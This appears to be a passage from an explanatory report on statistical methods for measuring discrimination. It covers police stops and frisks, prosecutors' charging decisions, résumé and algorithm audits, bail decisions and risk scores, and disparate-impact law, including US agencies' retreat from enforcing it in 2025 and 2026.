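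Adjusting for risk widens the gap seen in the raw data because officers more often frisked the Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who were less likely to be armed than the White pedestrians. The model estimates that 2.7 percent of the White pedestrians carried weapons, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black pedestrians and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. Officers also paid little attention to risk in general, frisking more than 40 percent of even the lowest-risk people.

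The larger estimate doesn't show that officers deliberately treated people differently by race. Jung and colleagues simulated officers who ignored race but relied on the same signs as real officers. The kitchen-sink regression correctly showed no difference in treatment. But at the same level of risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for White pedestrians, and risk-adjusted regression recovered these figures. An investigator looking for disparate treatment could reasonably start with the kitchen-sink regression, while risk-adjusted regression measures unjustified disparate impact.

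The gaps in the real data remained even after allowing for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. To check whether tripling was enough, the researchers deleted 20 recorded reasons for a stop from their simulated data and confirmed that the resulting range still contained the true gap. The method therefore works when factors like those on the form are missing, but an officer's unrecorded impressions could matter more than anything on the form.

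A single odds ratio can also hide variation across risk levels. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked Black pedestrians more often. Which of these two groups fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages over risk levels. Officers frisked both groups more often than White pedestrians at every level of risk, so the choice of average doesn't change the direction of those comparisons.

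### Objectives and outcome labels

Risk-adjusted regression requires the decision to have a measurable goal. Frisks suit it well because their legal purpose is to find weapons. But a police department might argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in dangerous neighborhoods. To allow for this, the regression in the last row of the table also controls for precinct and type of location, which reintroduces some included-variable bias. A university that wants promising students, a diverse class and a good orchestra would be much harder to study this way, because the analyst would first have to weigh those goals against one another.

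The recorded outcome must also mean the same thing for both groups. A weapon in a pocket is fairly objective evidence, although officers might search one group more thoroughly. Arrest records are less reliable. Suppose 20 percent of each group commits a new crime, and police catch half of the offenders in x1 but only a quarter of those in x0. The records will show reoffending rates of 10 percent for x1 and 5 percent for x0. If a court program treats x1 more harshly, the harsher treatment will then seem to reflect a difference in risk, and neither a better model nor more records of the same kind would correct the error.

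### People who never enter the records

The New York estimates cover only people whom officers had already stopped, so they leave out any discrimination in choosing whom to stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that such discrimination can also distort estimates of what happens after the stop.

Suppose officers see 1,000 people from each group in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 people commit an assault and 100 jaywalk. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but only the jaywalkers in x1. They use force in 40 percent of assault stops and 10 percent of jaywalking stops, regardless of group.

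The records will show 200 stops of x1 with 50 uses of force (25 percent) and 100 stops of x0 with 40 uses of force (40 percent). If the records omit the offense, officers will seem rougher with x0, even though ten members of x1 experienced force after stops that members of x0 would never have faced. The stop is a collider because both group and offense affect it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gap in the stop records | 25 − 40 = −15 points |
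| Effect of group on everyone officers saw | 5 − 4 = +1 point |
| Effect on stopped members of x1, if a change of group could prevent the stop | 10 of 200 = +5 points |
| Effect on stopped people, if the stop would happen anyway | 0 |

The gap in the records matches none of the three effects. Recording the offense would help only partly. The analyst could then compare people stopped for assault and correctly find no difference between x0 and x1, but the records would contain no jaywalkers from x0 to compare with those from x1.

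Knox and colleagues show how to recover the third row of the table. Let W = 1 mean that officers stopped the person, and let ρ be the share of x1's stops that would not have happened to members of x0. Then

effect on stopped members of x1 = P(Y | x1, W = 1) − (1 − ρ) × P(Y | x0, W = 1)

If the stopped members of x1 had belonged to x0, a share ρ of them would not have been stopped and would have experienced no force. The rest would have experienced force at the rate seen among stopped members of x0. Here ρ is one half, so 25 − 0.5 × 40 gives the correct 5 points.

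The formula assumes that officers record all their uses of force and never stop anyone only for belonging to x0. It also assumes that, after adjustment for the recorded factors, officers see the two groups in comparable circumstances. Knox and colleagues call this last assumption strong and add that every study of this kind makes it, often without saying so. It could fail if, for example, police are more heavily armed when they patrol minority neighborhoods.

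They applied the correction to the economist Roland Fryer's 2019 study of about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013. They could not estimate ρ from stop records, so they used a value of 0.32 from earlier research that compared stops with each group's past arrest rates. Another study supports a similar figure. Its adjusted estimates imply that 3.8 percent of White suspects' stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, compared with 2.5 percent of Black suspects' stops. If the extra stops of Black people never turned up evidence, they would have to make up 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34 percent, of all stops of Black people to explain the lower rate. If some did, the share would have to be higher. However, this calculation is a form of outcome test, so infra-marginality could undermine it if officers do not see the two groups in comparable circumstances.

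Police used force against Black and Hispanic civilians about 780,000 times in those records. The usual method implies that 10 percent of these uses would not have happened had the civilians been White, while the corrected figure is 39 percent. Most of the increase comes from ρ, the estimate of discriminatory stops, since the formula would give 32 percent even if officers treated everyone alike after stopping them. Doubts about ρ therefore apply to the 39 percent as well.

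For the average effect across all recorded stops, including those of White people, the method gives only a range, because the records don't show which stops of minorities would have happened anyway. It estimates that being Black rather than White led to at least 15.5 extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, compared with 3.9 under the usual method. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that a coding error set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one of the original tables for Black civilians, and that fixing it changes no substantive conclusion.

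Their claim that the usual method understates this average effect also requires force to be at least as common in stops that would happen to anyone as in discriminatory ones. *Bias both ways*, a technical note on the dispute, gives a counterexample. Half the officers make many stops and use little force. The other half are "lazy" and violent. They make few stops, but they stop minorities at twice the rate they stop White people and use force in 90 percent of those minority stops. Violent officers then make a quarter of minority stops but only a sixth of White stops. The records show a gap in force of about 28 points, while the average effect on people stopped is 26 points if race can also change whether the stop happens and 25 if it can't. The usual method therefore overstates both effects.

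The formula for stopped members of x1 does not need the extra assumption. In the counterexample ρ is one quarter, and the formula correctly gives 30 points, so the usual method still understates the harm to minorities who were stopped. The note therefore casts doubt on the handcuffing bounds but not on the 39 percent figure.

### Discrimination by a second decision-maker

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that discriminatory arrests need not prevent an analyst from measuring discrimination in what follows. After an arrest, a prosecutor reads the officer's report and decides whether to bring charges. The officer's perception of the suspect's race may have affected the arrest, but the prosecutor's perception comes later and cannot have done so. One can therefore ask what would happen if someone changed the stated race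 in the file before the prosecutor saw it. (Critics question whether such a change captures what race is.)

Let X now be race as the prosecutor perceives it, Y the decision to charge, and W = 1 an arrest. Z contains the other facts in the file, which count as confounders here because they are fixed before the prosecutor learns the person's race. Gaebler and colleagues estimate the average effect of X on the charging decision among people whom police arrested:

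P(Y(x1) | W = 1) − P(Y(x0) | W = 1)

They show that the data determine this effect under two conditions. One is overlap at every value of Z. The other is subset ignorability:

Y(x) is independent of X, given Z and W = 1, for x = x0 and x = x1

The condition requires that, among arrested people whose files are alike apart from race, Black and White people would be charged at the same rate if the prosecutor believed they were all White. The same must hold if the prosecutor believed they were all Black. When this condition holds, the analyst can compare the two groups' charging rates at each value of Z and average the differences over everyone arrested. It fails if, for instance, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst lacks, and White suspects' cases include such statements more often.

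In a simulation of this, officers watch for drug deals, which 30 percent of White people and 20 percent of Black people are making. In one version, a person's chance of arrest is 10 percent, plus 30 percentage points for making a drug deal and 30 for being Black. Officers also report a deal 10 points more often for Black suspects than for White suspects who behaved identically. An arrested person's chance of being charged by the prosecutor is 20 percent, plus 40 points for a past drug conviction, 20 for a report of a deal and 30 for being Black.

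An analyst who has the report, the criminal history and the stated race recovers the prosecutor's 30-point penalty without knowing how officers choose whom to arrest. Without the report, the estimate falls to about 28 points. Officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds, so reports mention a deal for 48 percent of Black arrestees, compared with 58 percent of White arrestees. If the analyst can't adjust for these weaker cases, they partly offset the prosecutor's bias in the estimate. Gaebler and colleagues varied both penalties between 20 and 40 points. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 94 to 96 percent of the time with the report, but at most 30 percent of the time without it.

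They then studied felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large US county. The comparison by race covers 25,918 cases, and the comparison by sex covers 34,871. They adjusted for criminal history, alleged offenses, location, weapons and other details.

| Comparison | Charging rates | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points (1.4 to 3.7) |
| Black with White suspects | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points (−1.8 to 0.2) |

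The researchers conclude that perceived race and sex had limited effects on charging. Their data lack some things prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so they tested how much an unrecorded factor could change the results. A factor as closely related to race and charging as criminal history could not reverse the sign of either estimate, but one as powerful as the alleged offense could easily reverse the sign for race. In the most extreme case they considered, where the unrecorded factor was as powerful as everything on record except the offense, the true effect of race could exceed 13 points. The conclusion therefore depends on the unrecorded evidence being much less informative than the recorded evidence.

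Even a correct estimate of zero discrimination in charging would not measure discrimination in the arrests. Among 1,637 drug-possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and White suspects at almost the same rate, about 46 percent. Yet 62 percent of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Gaebler and colleagues measure the discrimination added by the second decision-maker. If police arrest a Black man for something they would ignore in a White man, and the prosecutor would charge anyone with the same case file, Gaebler and colleagues would find no discrimination. Knox and colleagues mostly measure the effect of race across the whole encounter, so they would count the charge as discriminatory because a White man would never have faced it. The first measure fits a complaint against the prosecutor, while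 the second fits the question of how much worse the man fared because of his race.

They also disagree about when subset ignorability is believable. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that it is a "knife-edge" condition that holds only if separate biases happen to cancel. In the jaywalking example, officers would have to use force equally often against jaywalkers and people who commit assault. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people of different races to encounters with police would not make that true.

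According to the reply, the condition also holds, without any coincidence, if there is no discrimination in the stops or if no hidden factor influences both the stop and the later decision. Knox and colleagues find either case implausible for police use of force, because the same officer makes both decisions, and the suspicion that prompts a stop may also prompt violence. But if a prosecutor deciding on charges sees only the file, the officer's suspicion can affect the charge only through the file, and an analyst who has the whole file can adjust for it. Gaebler and colleagues accept that force by a single officer is hard to study, since it is difficult to imagine changing the officer's perception of race halfway through an encounter.

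Discrimination is harder to estimate when the analyst has only part of the file, as in the county data. Gaebler and colleagues treat this as ordinary omitted-variable bias, which better records can reduce and sensitivity analysis can measure. But discriminatory arrests could make the missing evidence differ by race. If officers arrest White people only when the case is strong, White suspects' files will tend to contain better forensic evidence, and prosecutors who favor White suspects could still appear even-handed to an analyst who can't see that evidence. An estimate close to zero is therefore weaker evidence of fairness when there is reason to suspect that the arrests were discriminatory.

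Knox and colleagues recommend collecting data on people whom police see but do not stop. On a highway, researchers could take a random sample of passing cars from traffic cameras and use license plates to find out which ones police pulled over. Knowing how often officers stop each group would let them calculate the effect on everyone seen:

P(Y | x1, W = 1) × P(W = 1 | x1) − P(Y | x0, W = 1) × P(W = 1 | x0)

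In the jaywalking example, this is 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01, the correct 1 point. The calculation still assumes that the cameras and linked records capture whatever officers can see before a stop, such as a car's speed and condition. It also starts when a car comes into view, so it leaves out any discrimination in deciding which roads to patrol.

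## Experiments and quasi-experiments: what they add to observational estimates

In an observational study, applicants from two groups may differ in ways that the decision-maker noticed but nobody recorded. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher chooses what the decision-maker sees. Where an experiment is impossible, as in a criminal court, researchers can use a quasi-experiment, which relies on an ordinary practice that works like random assignment, such as a rota that determines which judge hears a case.

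### Audit studies

In an audit study, researchers present decision-makers with applicants who differ in a signal of group membership but are otherwise alike. Many audits use fictitious résumés. The researcher randomly assigns each one a distinctively White or Black name, sends it to an employer with a vacancy, and records whether the employer calls back. Random assignment prevents systematic differences in qualifications between the two groups, so a gap in callbacks must be a response to the name. An audit therefore estimates a controlled direct effect of perceived group membership, with the mediators fixed at whatever the résumé contains. The effect may differ for applicants with other qualifications.

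An audit can measure average discrimination across many employers without showing which of them discriminate. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) notes that many employers in these studies probably discriminate illegally but would not have called back any of the fictitious applicants, whatever their race. Suppose an employer calls back 30 percent of White applicants and 15 percent of Black applicants. If it receives two applications from each group, it has a 35 percent chance of calling back nobody and appearing even-handed. The paper recommends combining an employer's own record with evidence on how common discrimination is among similar employers.

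Because the applications are otherwise identical, an audit cannot detect discrimination that works through other characteristics. An audit of Duke Power would have compared Black and White workers with the same schooling, so it would have missed the effect of the diploma requirement that the Supreme Court struck down. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) adds that researchers cannot run such audits where the stakes are high and people meet face to face, as at a bail hearing.

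### Audits of algorithms

An auditor with access to an algorithm can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's recorded sex. If the algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor sees both potential outcomes for one application, which nobody can do with a human decision-maker. The auditor can also try thousands of combinations of characteristics and find, for example, a penalty that applies only to applicants without a license. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, so its auditor has to run each version many times and compare the averages.

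An auditor with access to the algorithm can compute its decision for any value of the mediators W, but an indirect effect also depends on which values people would have had as members of the other group. Estimating those values requires evidence about schools, employers and neighborhoods. A program that has no field for race will pass any test that changes only race, even if its other inputs put one group at a disadvantage.

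### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) extends the audit to cover earlier decisions. A 2024 draft introduces the idea with an imaginary clinic, where a nurse records each patient's medical history and a physician then decides whether to recommend screening for colorectal cancer. In the example, three economists study the clinic and reach different conclusions.

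| What the economist holds equal | Who gets more recommendations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file the physician reads | Black patients, by a little | The physician partly corrects for the nurses' notes |
| The history the patient tells the nurse | White patients, by a little | Nurses describe White patients' histories in more serious terms |
| Whether the patient has cancer | White patients, by a lot | Black patients less often know their family's medical history |

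All three can be right, because each starts the comparison at a different point. Bohren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to choose which decisions to study and to state a qualification, q, that summarizes what people bring with them when they reach the first of those decisions. Let H(a, b) be the acceptance rate at the final decision for people with qualification q, if the decision-maker treats them as members of group a and their mediators are those that group b has by then. The advantaged group's lead divides as follows:

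Total discrimination = H(x0, x0) − H(x1, x1)

Direct discrimination = H(x0, x1) − H(x1, x1)

Systemic discrimination = H(x0, x0) − H(x0, x1)

Systemic discrimination resembles an indirect effect, but it includes only differences that arise after people enter the chosen set of decisions. If the set contains only the final decision, q is everything in the file, and total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If the set contains every decision in people's lives and the groups start out alike, total discrimination is the whole observed gap. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) also interprets the systemic part as discrimination at earlier stages of life or in other spheres. As with the Kitagawa decomposition, the sizes of the direct and systemic parts can depend on whether the groups' treatment or their mediators are changed first.

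An iterated audit measures direct discrimination at each decision and how the result of the earlier decision affects the later one. Adding up the results of separate audits would not measure total discrimination, because they leave out the second effect. For example, a small bias in awarding internships could have large consequences if employers later require an internship, or none if they ignore internships.

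### Work experience and recommendation letters

In the first of two field experiments, on race and work experience, Bohren and colleagues sent about 1,000 fictitious applications to US automotive firms, which earlier research had found to have especially large racial gaps in callbacks. Some applicants had no work experience, and others had held one similar job.

| Applicants | White names called back | Black names called back | Gap |
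|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would find only the 4-point gap and miss how discrimination against beginners affects who gets experience. To estimate this effect, the researchers counted local vacancies (the median was eight) and surveyed 107 hiring managers. The managers expected callbacks to lead to job offers 55 percent of the time for beginners and 71 percent of the time for experienced applicants.

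A rough calculation shows how the first round affects the second. Suppose every beginner applies for eight jobs and the employers decide independently. About 70 percent of White beginners and 45 percent of Black beginners would get at least one offer. If everyone then applies for one more job, some with experience from the first round and some without, a White applicant has a 19.7 percent chance of an offer and a Black applicant 12.7 percent. Of that 7-point gap, 2 points are systemic if we value experience by how employers treat White applicants, and 3 points if we value it by how they treat Black applicants.

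Bohren and colleagues calculate that the systemic part accounts for nearly half of second-round discrimination in a market with the median number of vacancies. The share is smaller where there are very few vacancies, because hardly anyone gains experience, and where there are very many, because nearly everyone does. The estimate is imprecise because, after adjustment for city, experience reduces the racial gap in callbacks by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.4, which is just compatible with no reduction.

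The second experiment, on sex and recommendation letters, began with an audit of a language model. The researchers gave the model résumés for science and technology jobs, changing only whether the name was male or female, and asked it to write recommendation letters. The letters differed in how they described leadership, independence and warmth, much as earlier studies had found in letters written by people. For instance, the model described one man as "self-driven" and one woman as "diligent".

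They then recruited 296 hiring managers. Each manager rated four candidates on how likely the manager was to recommend them for the next stage and what hourly wage the manager expected them to earn. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real applicants. Some candidates had a man's name and a letter written for a man, some had a woman's name and the same letter with the name and pronouns changed, and some had a woman's name and a letter written for a woman.

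| Comparison | Type of discrimination | Women's disadvantage in hiring | Women's disadvantage in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with man's letter, woman with woman's letter | Total | 0.29 standard deviations | 0.31 standard deviations |
| Man and woman, both with man's letter | Direct | Not significant | Not significant |
| Woman with man's letter, woman with woman's letter | Systemic | 0.27 standard deviations | 0.43 standard deviations |

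A conventional audit, which uses the same letter for everyone, would have found no discrimination. Standard measures of the letters' language would have missed it too, because almost all of women's disadvantage remained after controlling for how much each letter stressed ability, leadership and similar qualities.

The result shows what can happen when a language model writes the letters, but is only indirect evidence about human letter writers. The letters also vary in quality by chance, and the published standard errors for the language analysis account for differences between managers but not between letters. They would be too small if a few unusually strong or weak letters influenced many ratings.

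### Bail decisions and selectively observed outcomes

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull study a decision that no audit can reach. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, often on condition of paying bail. Let Y be release, and let M = 1 for a defendant who would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. This is the defendant's misconduct potential. The researchers define discrimination as the gap in release rates between White (x0) and Black (x1) defendants with the same M:

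gap = (1 − μ) × [P(Y | x0, M = 0) − P(Y | x1, M = 0)] + μ × [P(Y | x0, M = 1) − P(Y | x1, M = 1)]

Here μ is the share of all defendants with M = 1. The gap measures disparate impact, so it includes disparities caused by a judge who favors White defendants and by a race-blind judge who relies on criminal records that overstate Black defendants' risk because of past policing. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the gap is total discrimination with misconduct potential as the qualification. It excludes any injustice that made the groups' misconduct potential differ.

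Misconduct is observed selectively, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. The records therefore contain M only for people whom judges released. The researchers solve this problem in three steps, using 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013.

1. **Compare judges who see similar defendants.** New York rotates judges through courtroom shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, it is largely chance who gets a lenient judge.
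2. **Estimate each group's average risk.** A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate of all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, and extend the pattern to a release rate of 100 percent. If misconduct were 26 percent for judges who release 70 percent of defendants and 32 percent for judges who release 90 percent, a straight line would reach 35 percent. The actual estimates are 34.6 percent for White defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.
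3. **Rescale the release rates.** Once average risk is known, the number of released people who did and did not commit misconduct is enough to calculate a release rate for each level of M.

The citywide figures, before any adjustment for court and time, show how the third step works.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
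| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate if M = 1 | 204/346 = 59% | 231/436 = 53% |
| Release rate if M = 0 | 563/654 = 86% | 464/564 = 82% |

White defendants' release rate is higher by 6.0 points among people who would commit misconduct and by 3.8 points among the rest. About 39 percent of defendants are in the first group, so the weighted average is 4.7 points, out of a raw gap of 7.2. The calculation does not require knowing which detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

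Adjusted for court and time, the observed gap is 6.8 points, and Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of them, or 62 percent, to disparate impact. The other 2.6 points reflect the difference in risk. To close the 4.2-point gap, judges would have to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year or detain about that many more White defendants. An estimated 87 percent of judges release White defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap tends to be larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed ones.

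When the researchers also controlled for criminal history, charges and other case characteristics, the 4.2-point estimate shrank by 17 percent, a sign of included-variable bias. An ordinary regression with the same controls cannot adjust for misconduct potential and gives a gap of 5.2 points. That estimate has both omitted-variable and included-variable bias, which need not cancel.

Explaining why judges release the groups at different rates requires stronger assumptions, including a model of how judges predict risk and act on those predictions. Under that model, part of the gap comes from racial bias, in which judges apply a stricter standard to Black defendants or overestimate their risk. Part comes from statistical discrimination, in which judges use accurate information about a group's average risk to assess individuals. An outcome test limited to defendants whom judges barely released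 could detect racial bias but not statistical discrimination.

### The same measure applied to an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) apply the method to a program that recommends which defendants to release. They trained it to predict misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without race, ethnicity or sex, and set its cutoff so that it would recommend releasing 73 percent of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

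Measuring the program's disparate impact requires another estimate, because the program would release some people whom judges detained. The researchers need the share of each group that the program would release and that would then commit misconduct. They calculate this share among the people each judge released, and again extrapolate to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimates are 22.6 percent for White defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants. Dividing these by each group's average risk shows that the program would release about 65 percent of White defendants who would commit misconduct, compared with 49 percent of Black defendants who would.

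Averaged over both levels of M, the program recommends release 7.9 percentage points more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This is 76 percent of the overall 10.4-point gap in its recommendations. (The 2020 working paper by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull gives 8 points and 77 percent.) For a simpler program based on regression, the gap at equal misconduct potential is 6.7 points. Both programs have larger gaps than the 4.2 points estimated for the judges, even though an audit that changed only a defendant's race would find no effect in either program.

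About four-fifths of the gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. Among those who would not, the estimated difference also favors White defendants but is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The program could therefore pass a fairness test limited to defendants who would not commit misconduct.

### Building a non-discriminatory algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, go on to remove such gaps from risk scores. They concentrate on linear scores, which add up a defendant's characteristics with fixed weights. Let W_k be one characteristic, β_k its weight, and Γ_k the amount by which it is higher in x1 than in x0 among people with the same misconduct potential. The gap in scores at equal misconduct potential is then

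Δ = Σ Γ_k × β_k

Suppose Black defendants average half a conviction more than White defendants with the same misconduct potential, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score. Convictions then contribute 2 points to the gap. The remedy is to subtract Γ_k, here half a conviction, from the conviction count of every Black defendant (group x1) and fit the score to the corrected data. Any linear score built from corrected characteristics has an average gap of zero.

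With complete data, regressing each characteristic on race and misconduct potential (M) would give Γ_k. But M is observed only for released defendants, so the researchers again use the variation among judges. They estimate the average of M and its correlation with race and with each characteristic among released defendants, then extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone.

In a 2024 draft, Arnold and colleagues compare a conventional risk model with a corrected one, using New York data with 12 characteristics. The conventional model, trained only on released defendants, gives Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removes that gap and reduces the average squared prediction error by 12.1 percent.

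The gain in accuracy comes from training the model to predict misconduct for all defendants instead of only those whom judges released. That change alone reduces the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly affects the racial gap. The draft calls the combined improvement in fairness and accuracy a rare "free lunch", but a court that had already corrected for selection would make its predictions very slightly less accurate by removing the gap.

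The method sets the average gap in scores to zero, but release rates can still differ once a court applies a cutoff. In the New York data, the remaining gaps in recommendations are fairly small. The algorithm also requires each defendant's race as an input to make its corrections, and the researchers describe its legal standing as unclear.

### How far the bail estimates depend on their assumptions

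The estimates for judges and algorithms both rest on the extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone, and they change with the shape of the curve used. A straight line puts average risk at 33.8 percent for White defendants and 40.0 percent for Black defendants, and gives a disparate impact estimate of 5.4 points. A more flexible curve gives 4.2 points, the lowest of the three main estimates.

Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation on the misconduct rate predicted from recorded characteristics, which they could calculate for everyone. The extrapolated averages came close to the true ones. This is encouraging, but it tests only the part of risk that the records predict, and the method is meant to deal with the part they don't.

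Bounds provide a more direct check. If White defendants' average risk is 34.6 percent, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6 percent for there to be no disparate impact. That difference of 17 points is almost twice the estimated 9 points. Bounds can also avoid extrapolation by assuming nothing about the people whom lenient judges still detain. Disparate impact is then between 2 and 9 points based on judges who release 80 percent of defendants, and between 4 and 7 points based on judges who release 90 percent.

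Those release rates are adjusted for court and time, assuming that conditions in a courtroom shift all judges' decisions by the same amount. Relaxing this assumption leaves the estimates similar but makes some of them too imprecise to rule out zero.

The method also assumes that judges have a single legitimate aim, preventing misconduct, and that the researchers have measured misconduct correctly. If judges care more about violence than about missed court dates, two defendants with the same M may not be equally good candidates for release. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of missing court. Using only missed court dates, or only new arrests, gives results similar to the main estimate, and using only arrests for violent crime gives 6.8 points. Each of these checks covers one aim, so a judge who weighs several could still have a legitimate reason for part of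 the gap.

If police catch a larger share of Black than of White reoffenders, the arrest data will also make judges look fairer than they are. If a fifth of Black defendants' measured misconduct reflected heavier policing, among both released and detained defendants, the citywide estimate of disparate impact would rise from 4.7 to about 7 points. Missed court dates depend less on the police, so the similar result for that outcome is somewhat reassuring. Errors in arrest records would also affect an algorithm designed to give equal scores to defendants with equal misconduct potential.

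## Deciding which differences are allowable: legal standards and decompositions that make the choice explicit

Suppose an insurer and a university have data with the same pattern. People from certain zip codes have worse outcomes, members of x1 more often live in those zip codes, and adding zip code to a model makes its predictions more accurate. The insurer predicts flood damage, and zip code carries information about terrain. The university predicts whether a student will graduate, and zip code mainly carries information about family wealth and race. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) compare similar settings and accept zip code in the first but not in the second. This distinction can't come from the data, because the pattern is the same in both cases.

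One proposal is that a factor is legitimate if it belongs in the true process behind the outcome. A borrower's hair length fails this test because it is associated with sex but has no plausible influence on repayment. A factor that passes may still be prohibited. European insurers could use sex to set premiums until 2012, on the basis of actuarial statistics. They had to stop because the European Court of Justice ruled against the practice, not because the statistics were wrong. Legislatures and courts decide which factors are allowable for some decisions, and the analyst decides for the rest, often without saying so.

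### Griggs and the disparate-impact test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case about a diploma requirement for promotion, the US Supreme Court held that a rule can be illegal even if the employer applies it equally to everyone and means no harm. In the doctrine that grew out of the case, as Arnold and colleagues describe it, there are up to three questions:

1. Does the practice have an adverse impact on a protected group?
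2. If so, does it serve a substantial legitimate need? To establish business necessity, an employer has to show that the practice is related to performance in the job.
3. If it does, could the employer reasonably meet the same need in a way that creates less disparity? The Court clarified this point in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* in 1975.

Suppose a company is choosing among three promotion rules.

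| Rule | x0 eligible | x1 eligible | Eligible workers who would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Diploma | 60% | 20% | 71% |
| Skills test | 50% | 40% | 85% |

The diploma rule puts group x1 40 points behind and barely improves performance, so the company would lose on the second question, as Duke Power did. If 85 percent of diploma holders would do the job well, the company could justify the rule as a business necessity. It would probably still lose on the third question, because the skills test selects equally good workers and produces a gap of only 10 points.

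Under the third question, a factor's legitimacy depends on the alternatives. A company might reasonably rely on diplomas only until someone develops a good skills test. Plečko and Bareinboim's business-necessity sets list the permitted effects in advance and do not include this comparison.

Adverse impact has no fixed threshold. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, a selection rate below 80 percent of the other group's is a warning sign. The diploma rule produces a ratio of one-third, far below that level, while the skills test just reaches 80 percent. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that some computer scientists have mistaken this guideline for a rigid legal definition.

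Legitimate needs also vary by setting. US banking regulators have accepted reasons related to a lender's costs, profits or financial soundness. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the ideal test compares people with the same potential to achieve the legitimate objective, which is why their bail study compared defendants with equal misconduct potential. They think a plaintiff would probably need evidence of a disparity between such people to win, but that this evidence might not be enough. The result could depend, for instance, on whether another decision rule would achieve similar outcomes with less disparity.

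### US enforcement in late 2026

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from statutes, not the Constitution. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces it from Griggs to 1991, when Congress amended Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, but several federal agencies have stopped pursuing them.

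In April 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending cases and existing consent judgments. He also directed the attorney general to start repealing the disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds, and to examine whether federal law overrides similar state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves.

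Trump argues in the order that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes companies to balance their workforces by race. In calling the presumption nearly insurmountable, he leaves out the second question in the test, where an employer can justify its rule. The order contains no data on whether the doctrine leads companies to balance their workforces by race.

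The CFPB, which regulates consumer lending, issued its final rule in April 2026. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* page explains that the rule removes the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims in the credit regulation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* dates that test to 1977. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and set the rule to take effect on July 21, 2026.

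Other agencies moved in the same direction during 2026:

- In June, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In August, the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies consider race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
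- In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' arrest and conviction records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

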